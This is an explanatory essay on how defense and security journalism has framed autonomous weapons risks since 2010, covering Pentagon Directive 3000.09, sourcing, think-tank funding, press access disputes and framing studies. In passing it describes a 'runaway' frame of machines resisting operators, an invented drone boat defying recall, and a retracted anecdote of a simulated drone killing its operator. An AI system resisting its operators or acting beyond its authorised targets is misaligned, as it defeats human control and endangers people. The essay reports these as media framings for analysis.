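# How defense and security journalism has framed the risks of autonomous systems since 2010

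## Terms, outlets and readers

In military usage, autonomous systems are machines that carry out part of a mission without a person controlling every step. Examples include drones that can find their own way home, missiles that steer themselves onto a target, and defenses that can fire on incoming rockets faster than a crew could. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle trace the idea at least to the cybernetics of the 1940s and count the rush to build armed drones after the attacks of September 11, 2001 as one of its milestones. Since about 2010, reporters and analysts who write for defense readers have covered these machines regularly and have had to explain what could go wrong.

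Journalists have repeatedly framed the risk in five ways. In the runaway frame, a machine escapes or resists its operators. In the reliability frame, it malfunctions, or people trust it more than its testing justifies. In the escalation frame, machines start or widen a war faster than people can stop it. In the exploitation frame, an enemy deceives, jams, corrupts or takes over the machine. In the race frame, the danger is having fewer or worse machines than a rival. Most of the outlets are American and write mostly about the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025.

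### What a frame is

The term "framing" comes from the study of political news. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular reading. A complete frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though many texts include only some of these. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgment, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

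Omission matters as much as emphasis, which Entman illustrated with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program. When Kahneman and Tversky instead described the same programs by how many people would die, with either 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600, support for the certain program fell to 22 percent.

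Two reporters covering the same accident usually pick different facts, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reworded the same fact. Suppose that during an exercise an uncrewed US Navy patrol boat leaves its assigned area and heads toward a Chinese frigate, and the operators on shore need eleven minutes to stop it. Five headlines for this invented event follow.

| Frame | Headline | Problem and cause | Judgment | Remedy |
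|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | Robot boat defies recall order | The boat acted against its operators because it had the freedom to | Its makers gave it too much freedom | Keep a person in control, or ban such boats |
| Reliability | Navy sailed drone boat with unfinished steering software | Faulty code reached the sea because testing stopped early | Program managers were careless | Test more before fielding |
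| Escalation | Drone boat bore down on Chinese frigate for eleven minutes | Two navies came close to shooting because events outran the officers | Commanders gambled with a war | Keep such boats away from rivals |
| Exploitation | False GPS signals may have steered Navy drone boat | An enemy misled the boat through an unprotected signal | The enemy is hostile and the designers were naive | Harden the navigation |
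| Race | Navy sidelines drone boats after mishap as China builds more | The fleet is losing time because officials overreact to accidents | Caution is the irresponsible choice | Lift the halt and buy more boats |

All five headlines could be accurate at the same time, but their remedies conflict. A reader who accepts the reliability headline wants the program to slow down, while one who accepts the race headline wants it to speed up.

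Some scholars distrust the concept of framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar called definitions that rest on salience "too loose to have practical value." Graves-Sandriman (2026) quotes this criticism in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* but adopts Entman's definition anyway, adding four tests from Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have recognizable ideas and wording, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be visible to someone besides the researcher. Graves-Sandriman also complains that some studies claim to identify frames but only list topics. By the same standard, a defense article that mentions jamming belongs to the exploitation frame only if it presents the enemy's interference as the problem to fix.

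The five frames are not always easy to tell apart. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon "failure" covers malfunctions and coding errors as well as jamming, spoofing and decoys. A test engineer would say that a boat following a false GPS signal has failed, while an intelligence officer would say that an enemy has beaten it. The reliability and exploitation frames differ only in the cause the writer assigns, and one article can easily use both.

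Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it affected what readers think. A count of runaway stories is evidence about writers and editors, but connecting those stories to a Pentagon decision requires other evidence.

### Degrees of autonomy

Most of the working vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," a Pentagon policy from 2012. The definitions here come from the current January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

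A person actively controls a *remotely operated* platform from a distance. The MQ-9 Reaper, the large armed drone used in the wars after 2001, is a familiar example. Bareis and Bächle point out that such drones are remote-controlled robots that can do a few subtasks on their own, though they have become a popular symbol of machines that decide to kill.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may track and rank targets, time the shot and home in. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles, then dives onto its target and explodes). In earlier versions the operator did most of the flying and chose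 the target, and the guidance system could finish the dive if the radio link dropped.

An *operator-supervised* weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated edition of the directive, uses the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships as an example. Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system both have several modes with different amounts of autonomy, so the label applies better to a mode of operation than to the hardware.

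Under the Pentagon's definition, an *autonomous* weapon can choose targets and attack them after someone switches it on, with no more input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy has searched for and destroyed radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably met that definition all along.

Newcomers tend to misread two terms. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, though the name suggests a milder alternative. "Remotely operated" describes how a person controls the platform, not how its weapons choose targets, so a remotely operated aircraft can carry a semi-autonomous missile.

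Journalists more often describe autonomy in terms of a "loop." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, matches the phrases to the categories: "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which can mean deciding when, where and why to use the weapon without approving each shot. The Congressional Research Service corrects the press on two points. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports," and human judgment does not require manual control, contrary to what "is often reported." A reporter who relies on the mistaken version may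 conclude that programs the policy allows violate it.

There is no agreed international definition of "autonomous weapon," so even careful writers cannot settle what the term means. Some of the disagreement is about substance, such as whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owners let it do. Anduril, a US defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop," which would make it operator-supervised. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out an entire mission alone, yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final call on every attack. The same drone is therefore autonomous in capability, operator-supervised according to its marketing and semi-autonomous in use. The argument over the Turkish Kargu-2 has lasted longer. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and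 retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which STM, its manufacturer, disputes.

The categories are also imprecise. A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a whole model of tank is too broad. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, the directive does not make clear whether an operator has still selected those targets.

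People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Bareis and Bächle find the term applied to everything from drones to computer viruses. The Pentagon excludes cyber capabilities and mines from its directive. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a broader definition that would treat targeting software, which fuses sensor feeds and selects what to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

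As a result, two articles on "autonomous weapons" may describe different machines. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, pointed out that the 2023 edition dropped "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. The change looks alarming in a headline but alters very little.

### Who publishes, and for whom

The *trade press* serves people who work in the military or sell to it. Military Times has sections on pay, benefits and leaving the service, which suggests that its readers are service members and veterans. C4ISRNet has sections on electronic warfare, networks and industry, for people who build or buy military technology. DefenseScoop belongs to a group whose other titles cover federal technology and cybersecurity, and it also sells advertising and runs events.

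A typical trade story reports a narrow development early. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on a one-page memo, obtained by DefenseScoop, about a planned headquarters for the military's drones and robots. The article gives the dates for nominating a commander and for guidance on robotics career fields, which matter mainly to contractors and military officers. It is straight news with a little commentary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had named the project after the English victory at Agincourt in 1415, and Vincent notes in parentheses that France later won the war.

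Headlines about the same command differed on how far along it was. Three trade outlets published within about two hours of one another on September 30, 2026, the day Hegseth unveiled the idea. Military Times ran *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), Defense One ran *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), and DefenseScoop ran *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), which presented the command as already established. "Plans" has proved the most accurate verb, since a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, as Vincent's December article explains. The summary line on the Military Times story also described an acquisition system "that isn't keeping pace" with technology, without attributing the claim to anyone. The claim is part of the race frame, though few readers would take it for opinion.

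Trade reporters bring in analysis mostly by quoting experts. When the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023, it added an exemption from senior review, the approval by top officials that some autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers defenses that protect uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment. Breaking Defense quoted the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who said the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Scharre explained it with a less memorable example, an Aegis on an uncrewed vessel. Both readings are fair.

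*Insider commentary* sites publish specialists writing for other specialists. War on the Rocks runs essays on strategy and military affairs by officers, officials, veterans and scholars. Lawfare and Just Security lean toward law and policy, and their natural readers are government lawyers, congressional staff and academics. The pieces range from plain summary to open argument. *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons, 2023) is a short factual notice that Lawfare published two days after the new edition took effect. Just Security's essay on definitions puts its recommendation in the title. Readers who arrive through a search engine may not notice whether they are reading a summary or an argument.

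*Think tanks* produce longer reports and briefs for officials, their staffs and the reporters who will quote them. The Washington think tanks mentioned most often on this subject are CSIS, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. RAND, based in California, does technical and policy research. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London is the main British contributor to a largely American debate. Think tank output is often research, but it usually ends in advice. CSIS's brief on targeting software states the issue and calls for a new definition, new regulation and changes to doctrine, all in its first paragraph. Think tank writers may also have helped make the policy they explain. Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, then annotated its successor for CNAS as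 the organization's director of studies, so he is unusually well informed about the policy but hardly detached from it.

*General news outlets* reach everyone else, and stories move between them and the trade press in both directions. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) was an Associated Press article about a program to field large numbers of cheap drones, and C4ISRNet ran it for its specialist readers. Stories can be slow to move from the trade press to general outlets. In 2026, after the White House ordered an update to the directive, the political news site NOTUS introduced the directive to its readers in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* as "a relatively obscure Pentagon policy document," although it had been in force for nearly fourteen years.

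## How sources, money and access shape the coverage

Military drones are mostly tested on closed ranges, so a journalist usually gets the first fact from someone who was there or who wants the drone bought. The journalist then asks the Pentagon and the manufacturer for comment and, if there is time, calls an outside expert. An editor adds a headline and a picture. Any of these people can change which risk the reader hears about.

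### From a notice to a news story

When the Army wants a small drone that keeps searching for enemy vehicles after losing its radio link, the first public sign is often a notice on a federal contracting website, which trade reporters check routinely. The Army lists the range, weight and delivery date it wants, and may include a phrase like "autonomous target recognition," but it rarely explains what the operator will do. A reporter on deadline has to guess, and may guess wrong. In 2019, for example, after the Army posted a notice for ATLAS, an aid for tank gunners, some headlines described it as a killing machine.

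Reporters covering a military drone rely on several kinds of sources, each with typical gaps. The company that wins the contract announces the award and later releases video of a successful flight. An official mentions the drone at a briefing, or an officer talks about it more freely at a conference. Somebody may leak a memo about delays. Months later, a think tank publishes a report on similar drones, often citing the earlier news stories.

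| Source | What the reporter gets | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract notice | Requirements, dates, sometimes a price | Whether the machine works and what its operator does |
| Company announcement | A successful flight, video, a quotation from an executive | Failed flights, test conditions, how much a person helped |
| Official briefing | The policy and the reason for buying, often a rival's arsenal | Disagreements inside the Pentagon, detailed test results |
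| Conference talk | Candid or speculative remarks | Whether the events described took place |
| Leaked memo | Deadlines and disputes that officials had not announced | What happened next, and why someone leaked it |
| Think tank report | History, comparison with rivals, recommendations | Classified evidence, and sometimes the donors' stake in the advice |

Careful reporters combine sources, as Vincent did with the leaked memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command. Conference talks are especially risky to use alone. A US Air Force colonel's 2023 remarks about a simulated drone that killed its operator became world news before the colonel explained that nobody had run the simulation.

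Company announcements carry a less obvious risk, because a reporter can turn one into an accurate article without calling anyone else. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of AI coverage in three prominent US daily newspapers, found a cautious tone overall, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The study covered AI news in general, so it is only suggestive about the defense trade press. It also doesn't show whether the lack of other sources made the tone more positive, since editors may see no need for a second source in a minor product story with little to dispute.

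Companies are prominent in AI news outside the United States too. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, examined one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from November 2020 to November 2022. Business and scientific voices were prominent, most positions were favorable, and ethics got little space. Military stories may give more space to ethics, since earlier research that Zai and colleagues cite found ethical framing more often in AI news about the military.

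### Money behind the outside experts

Reporters who want an independent expert to balance a one-sided defense story often call someone at a think tank, and many think tanks take money from weapons makers. The Quincy Institute (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained US military policy, found that the 100 largest defense companies gave the 50 leading American think tanks more than $34.7 million from 2019 to 2023. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million, CNAS $6.6 million and CSIS $4.1 million, together about 60 percent of the total. CNAS published Scharre's annotated edition of the autonomy directive, and CSIS published the brief that called for treating targeting software as a weapon.

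The real total is probably higher. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), an On Think Tanks article by one of the study's co-authors, reports that 18 of the 50 disclose nothing about their funders.

The Quincy Institute's earlier study, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023), looked at whom newspapers quote. Researchers identified donors for 27 of 33 highly ranked foreign policy think tanks. They then searched the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from March 2022 through January 2023 for articles that mentioned any of the 33 in connection with US arms and the war in Ukraine. Of 1,247 mentions, 1,064 (85 percent) were of think tanks with defense funding, 147 were of think tanks without it, and 36 were of think tanks whose donors the researchers could not identify.

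Think tanks with defense money received about seven times as many mentions in total as those without it, but much of that gap reflects how common defense money is. Of the 27 think tanks with known donors, 21 had some. They averaged about 51 mentions each, roughly twice the average of about 25 for the others.

Even that figure depends on how Quincy classified a few organizations. It counted the Carnegie Endowment, which had 109 mentions, as funded, although defense contractors supply less than 1 percent of Carnegie's money. Moving Carnegie to the unfunded group would change the averages to about 48 mentions for funded organizations and 37 for unfunded ones. Leaving out Human Rights Watch, which is as much a campaign group as a think tank, would widen the gap again, because it supplied 118 of the 147 unfunded mentions in Quincy's count. Quincy classified RAND as funded because US national security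 agencies provide more than half its revenue, but RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon.

The Quincy Institute also reviewed the ten most recent Ukraine publications from each of the top ten think tanks, and the last ten press mentions of each of the five most-cited. Analysts at funded think tanks more often supported sending weapons or raising military spending, while Carnegie's mostly explained Russian politics. Quincy calls this a correlation and does not claim that money changed analysts' views. Donors may choose think tanks that already agree with them.

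Interviews give some idea of how money could influence analysts. Quincy's brief summarizes a study by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who talked to grant managers and to current and former employees of think tanks funded by the nuclear weapons industry. Outright censorship was fairly rare, but nearly all the analysts said they had censored themselves to avoid alienating funders. Egeland and Pelopidas argued that funding also affects which experts get a platform at all. The brief also cites a New York Times investigation of CSIS, whose staff took the recommendations of a February 2014 report on drones to Pentagon officials and congressional staff. According to the newspaper, the report matched the defense industry's priorities.

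Quincy found no disclosure of the funding in any of the press mentions it read closely. It also found that the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and the trade outlet Defense News had cited a CSIS proposal for a "strategic munitions reserve" without noting that CSIS takes money from arms makers. Asked why a CSIS report on munitions stocks did not disclose that funding, a CSIS spokesperson said that "the conclusions of our scholars are theirs alone." CSIS lists its donors on its website and names a report's sponsor when there is one, but it paid for this report out of general funds. The Heritage Foundation told Quincy it had decided to stop taking defense industry money. The American Enterprise Institute did not respond.

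All of this evidence concerns Ukraine, so applying it to autonomous systems requires care. The race frame suits companies that sell drones, the exploitation frame suits those that sell jam-resistant navigation, and the reliability frame suits those that sell testing. Defense money could therefore support experts on nearly every side of the argument. But companies have no obvious reason to fund the case for buying fewer machines or none, so an effect of funding is most likely to appear in how that option is covered.

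### Access to the Pentagon

A reporter can also check a company's account by asking people inside the Pentagon. For decades, press credentials let journalists work in the building, attend briefings called at short notice and talk to officials before and after them. In *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that these informal conversations can be crucial for context and detail. A reporter covering the Army's drone might learn from one that the successful flight in the company's video was the third attempt.

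The Pentagon began restricting this access in May 2025, when it closed the area around Hegseth's office to journalists and required escorts in other parts of the building. In September it issued a form for reporters to sign. The form stated that an official must approve information before release "even if it is unclassified" (European Security & Defence, 2025). The final version of October 6 allowed the Pentagon to revoke a credential for "solicitation" of non-public information. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, had told a press freedom group that the policy was meant to stop reporters from encouraging staff to break disclosure rules and did not restrict reporting or publishing. *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon* (Bauder, 2025) reported that officials called the rules "common sense" for handling a "very disruptive" press.

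Eight trade publications jointly refused to sign the Pentagon's media policy on October 15, the deadline. Aviation Week, Breaking Defense, Defense Daily, Defense One, Defense News, Inside Defense, Military Times and USNI News endorsed Defense One's *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon* (2025). They objected that the policy threatened to punish reporters for asking legitimate questions. They added that reporters already needed an escort to visit the military services' public affairs offices, where a trade reporter would normally go with a question about a particular program.

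General news outlets refused too. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026). In a statement reproduced by the Media Law Resource Center (2025), the association warned that the policy would also intimidate people in the department who might talk to reporters.

The Pentagon then gave credentials to a new group of outlets, most of them friendly to the Trump administration. The podcaster Tim Pool, who was part of the group, said his outlet was "not an investigative news organization." Officials also applied the rule on solicitation unevenly. They accepted a request for tips from the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer but said a Washington Post tip line broke the policy because it targeted military personnel and Pentagon employees.

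The New York Times sued in December 2025, and on March 20, 2026, Friedman ruled in its favor, finding that the policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments. Part of the problem was that the rules were vague. They covered "controlled unclassified information," a label with 113 categories, and a reporter cannot know in advance which questions will lead an official to disclose it. A reporter could lose the credential for asking about a delayed drone test.

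Within days the Pentagon issued a new policy requiring escorts for reporters everywhere on its grounds. In April an appeals court temporarily left the escort rule in place because Friedman's original order had not dealt with it. The Times challenged the rule in a second lawsuit, and on June 30 Friedman blocked it as retaliation for the newspaper's journalism. On July 16, in *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon keep the rule while the case continues. The majority reasoned that a rule applied equally to all reporters was unlikely to be retaliation against one newspaper. Judge Garcia dissented, arguing that the government should not escape a retaliation claim by punishing everyone. The court scheduled written arguments through September 18.

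Reporters can read contract notices, watch company videos and attend industry conferences without a Pentagon badge, but they need one to meet the people who could tell them what those sources leave out. The restrictions therefore probably push autonomy coverage toward the sources that provide the least information about failures.

Leaks have continued, though. Two days after the walkout, Reuters broke the news that the US military was holding two survivors of its boat strikes in the Caribbean, and more than a year later DefenseScoop obtained a memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Press Leaves the Pentagon* (2025) argues that closeness to power may not be the best way to report on government. But in a timeline the magazine also published, Tara Copp of the Washington Post said that only relationships built during years of access had made it possible to keep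 reporting, and that a newcomer "would have a very difficult time." If Copp is right, coverage will suffer more as experienced reporters retire.

### Pictures and headlines

Limits on access also affect news photography. In March 2026 the Pentagon barred photographers from briefings on the Iran war because Hegseth's staff disliked some photographs, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How the Pentagon is trying to control the narrative* (2026).

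Autonomy is hard to photograph, since a drone that chooses its own targets looks the same as one that does not. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, describes two common solutions. One is a stock image of a humanoid robot, often with red eyes and a gun, which suggests the runaway frame whatever the article is about. The other is an official photograph. The Pentagon's pictures are in the public domain, so any outlet can use them for free, and they usually show equipment in training or trials. Official photographs are unlikely to show a failed test or a destroyed house. Editors often choose pictures of the MQ-9 Reaper, which is not an autonomous weapon.

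Robot imagery also comes from outside the press. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, and a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance to a 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze also notes that many outlets have dropped such images, and that some print captions explaining that killer robots do not look like this. The essay gives examples but no counts, so it cannot show how common either kind of picture is in the trade press.

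Headlines can produce a similar effect through grammar. Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Anthropomorphising AI in War* criticizes North American news outlets for headlines that make software the actor, such as "Is AI deciding who America bombs?" and "AI is now in the war room." Such headlines leave out the officers who approve strikes and the companies that built the software. A Toronto Star producer told the magazine that newsrooms tend to write headlines for engagement, and that technology reporters may repeat developers' language without noticing.

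The evidence for this argument is thin. The magazine reviewed more than 100 headlines but did not explain clearly how it chose them or how many had the fault. One of its examples, "Modern warfare being reshaped by AI," hardly suggests that AI has a mind. The sample also came from general and technology outlets. The three trade headlines about the Autonomous Warfare Command all had Hegseth or the United States as their subject, but three headlines about an official announcement are weak evidence.

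Some of the wording comes from the Pentagon, which defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "select and engage targets." A reporter who writes that a drone selected a target is therefore using official language. But someone chose the search area, decided which objects would count as targets and launched the drone, and readers are more likely to blame the machine when the report leaves that person out.

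### Critical stories in dependent outlets

In October 2025, eight trade outlets refused the Pentagon's new press access policy, giving up access that was valuable to their business, and criticized the Pentagon in public. Their refusal is strong evidence against part of the view that outlets dependent on defense advertising, official access and contractor-funded experts will avoid criticizing the people they depend on. Inside Defense covered its own refusal in *Wave of news outlets reject Pentagon's new press access policy* (Bertuca, 2025), with an editor's note explaining that the policy would affect the author. The newspaper articles that Quincy examined gave readers no comparable notice about the think tanks.

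Ordinary coverage offers milder examples, such as Kallenborn's remark about robot dogs in Breaking Defense and the leaked memo in DefenseScoop.

In each of these cases, however, the target was the Pentagon or its policy. Companies that sell drones have good reason to advertise in publications their buyers read, and an editor who embarrasses an advertiser risks losing that revenue. A fair test of advertising's influence would compare how an outlet covers failed trials by its advertisers with how it covers failed trials by other companies. It would also have to account for stories that reporters never proposed, which don't appear in an archive. The munitions coverage in Defense News points to a subtler problem than suppression, because the outlet reported the proposal without telling readers that arms makers helped fund the think tank behind it.

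## What studies have measured about the coverage and its effect on readers

Sources, funders and editors may all push coverage toward one account of risk, but measuring how far requires counting what outlets published. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has made two such counts, both of news about AI in general. Political scientists have also tested whether describing an autonomous weapon differently changes people's opinions of it. They mostly surveyed the public, so their results apply only indirectly to the officers and officials who read the trade press.

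### CSET's two counts

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published from 2012 to 2019. It looked for the "AI Competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. This frame is broader than the race frame in defense coverage because it includes a "battle for talent" between companies as well as an arms race between governments.

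The number of articles that framed AI as a race grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. A share can fall while the number rises if total AI coverage grows faster. For example, if an outlet ran 10 race articles out of 50 on AI one year and 40 out of 400 a few years later, the number would quadruple while the share fell from 20 to 10 percent. CSET took the declining share as a sign that reporting had become more sophisticated and diverse.

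The researchers also sorted the articles by why the writer brought up a race. Most did so to explain the state of the world, while others wanted to motivate a change in policy or criticize the idea of a race. These last two purposes were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis alongside news, than in Reuters, a news agency. Elsa Kania's 2018 Defense One article, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, appears from its title to criticize the idea. In the United States, the people most often associated with using the idea to motivate policy change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon.

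The second study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 US news sources from 2012 to 2020. It added three frames to the competition frame: "Killer Robots," about weapons that attack without human supervision; "World Without Work," about AI replacing workers; and "Economic Gold Rush," about AI producing great wealth. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four frames. Competition appeared 1,702 times, in about 1.4 percent of AI articles, and Killer Robots 480 times, in about 0.4 percent.

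In 2015, when both frames reached their highest share, Killer Robots was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, with 96 uses to Competition's 728. The counts and percentages that Imbrie and colleagues give for 2020 imply about 56,000 AI articles that year, nearly half the total for all nine years. On that estimate, Killer Robots fell from an average of about 0.55 percent of AI articles in 2012–2019 to 0.2 percent in 2020, while Competition went from 1.4 percent to 1.3. The Killer Robots share fell because journalists were writing far more about other AI topics, even though the 96 killer-robot stories of 2020 were twice the earlier yearly average of 48.

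The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the 2015 peak. Fewer than 70,000 of the articles come from the first eight years, and the early years probably contributed the fewest, so a burst of stories about one event could change a year's share a lot. Imbrie and colleagues note that the peak coincided with heavy publicity work by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They also suggest that a smaller rise in 2017 could be related to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral after its debut at a United Nations arms meeting. Both explanations are plausible, but the only evidence for them is the timing.

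*Contending Frames*, by Imbrie and colleagues, suggests that talk of competition hardened in specialist foreign policy outlets between 2012 and 2015 and may then have spread to general audiences. Their numbers give this little support. The competition frame's share peaked in 2015 in both of their studies, so the specialist outlets show no clear lead over the general ones, and the two studies used different sets of sources. If the idea did spread, it could as easily have moved from general outlets to specialist ones, or started with politicians whom both quote.

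### What the searches caught and missed

CSET's categories only partly match the five frames common in defense coverage. At the end of *Contending Frames*, Imbrie and colleagues list several "proto-frames" that they noticed but did not count. Two of these are close to the escalation and reliability frames.

| Frame in defense coverage | Closest CSET category | Uses counted, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
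| Race | Competition, including competition between companies | 1,702 |
| Runaway | Killer Robots, including legal and moral arguments for a ban | 480 |
| Escalation | "Speeding Bullet": AI accelerates warfare and decisions | Not counted |
| Reliability | "House of Cards": AI is brittle and fails in unfamiliar conditions | Not counted |
| Exploitation | None | Not counted |

Even the two counted categories are rough, because a computer searched the 125,567 articles for words and nobody read them all to see what they argued. An article counted as Killer Robots if it mentioned AI along with a term such as "autonomous weapons," "human control," "existential risk," "autonomy" or "DOD Directive 3000.09." A calm explanation of the directive in a trade outlet would therefore count, even if it corrected the claim that killer robots were coming. An article about self-driving cars could also count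 if it used the word "autonomy." The search also accepted "ban" or "prohibition" near a mention of AI, which could bring in a story about banning AI from job interviews.

Imbrie and colleagues left "terminator" off the list because it produced too many false matches. The word appeared in 71 of the 480 Killer Robots articles, about 15 percent, which is some evidence against the complaint that writers on this subject routinely invoke the Terminator films.

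The search for Competition articles required a term like "arms race," "battle," "rivalry" or "conflict" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The distance rule made this search stricter, but it still could not separate articles about competition with China's armed forces from articles about competition between software companies. Companies that develop AI made up 36 percent of the organizations mentioned in Competition articles, compared with 17 percent for US government bodies.

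Press releases and investor publications account for much of the Competition frame's lead over Killer Robots. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 Competition uses. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, bring the total to 509, or 30 percent. Four investor publications (Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha and Investor's Business Daily) add another 293. Without these seven sources, Competition falls to 900 uses and Killer Robots to 424, so the ratio between them drops from about 3.5 to 1 to about 2 to 1. In the New York Times, Killer Robots was the more common frame, with 121 uses to 105.

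The search also missed articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 in which it had found no frame and judged that six should have counted, which they present as a small number. Most of the others promoted a product, mentioned AI in passing or used a frame that CSET had not counted. The 2.4 percent rate is low, but across the roughly 122,000 unframed articles it would mean about 2,900 missed, nearly as many as the search found. A sample of 250 gives only a rough estimate, so the true number could be half that or double it.

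None of the 21 sources with the most framed articles in *Contending Frames* specializes in defense, though one, CQ Roll Call, covers Congress. The study's database also lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. *Contending Frames* is therefore good evidence that American business and general news outlets wrote more about competition than about killer robots. The best evidence on the defense press is still *Mainframes*, which compares Defense One with Reuters but stops in 2019.

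Later counts cover the general press. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyzed 5,846 articles from widely read, free English-language news sites over the twelve months around the chatbot's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. A rise that large would shrink almost any military frame's share of AI coverage even if defense reporting did not change, so a future study would do better to count articles about autonomous systems than articles about AI. There appears to be no published count of these frames in defense outlets since 2020, a period that includes the war in Ukraine, the 2023 reissue of the autonomy directive and the 2026 war with Iran.

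### "Killer robots" and science fiction

In a May 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the phrase "killer robots" accounts for much of the persuasive effect of the campaign for a ban, as the campaign's critics have long suspected. Some respondents, chosen at random, read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons." The choice of words made no significant difference, according to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2013). Overall, 55 percent opposed such weapons and nearly 20 percent were unsure.

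Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied films in an experiment published in an academic journal in 2018. They also described it on Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and shows they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that movie robots would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterward.

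Asking the film questions first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did using the phrase "killer robots." People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but asking about films first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves.

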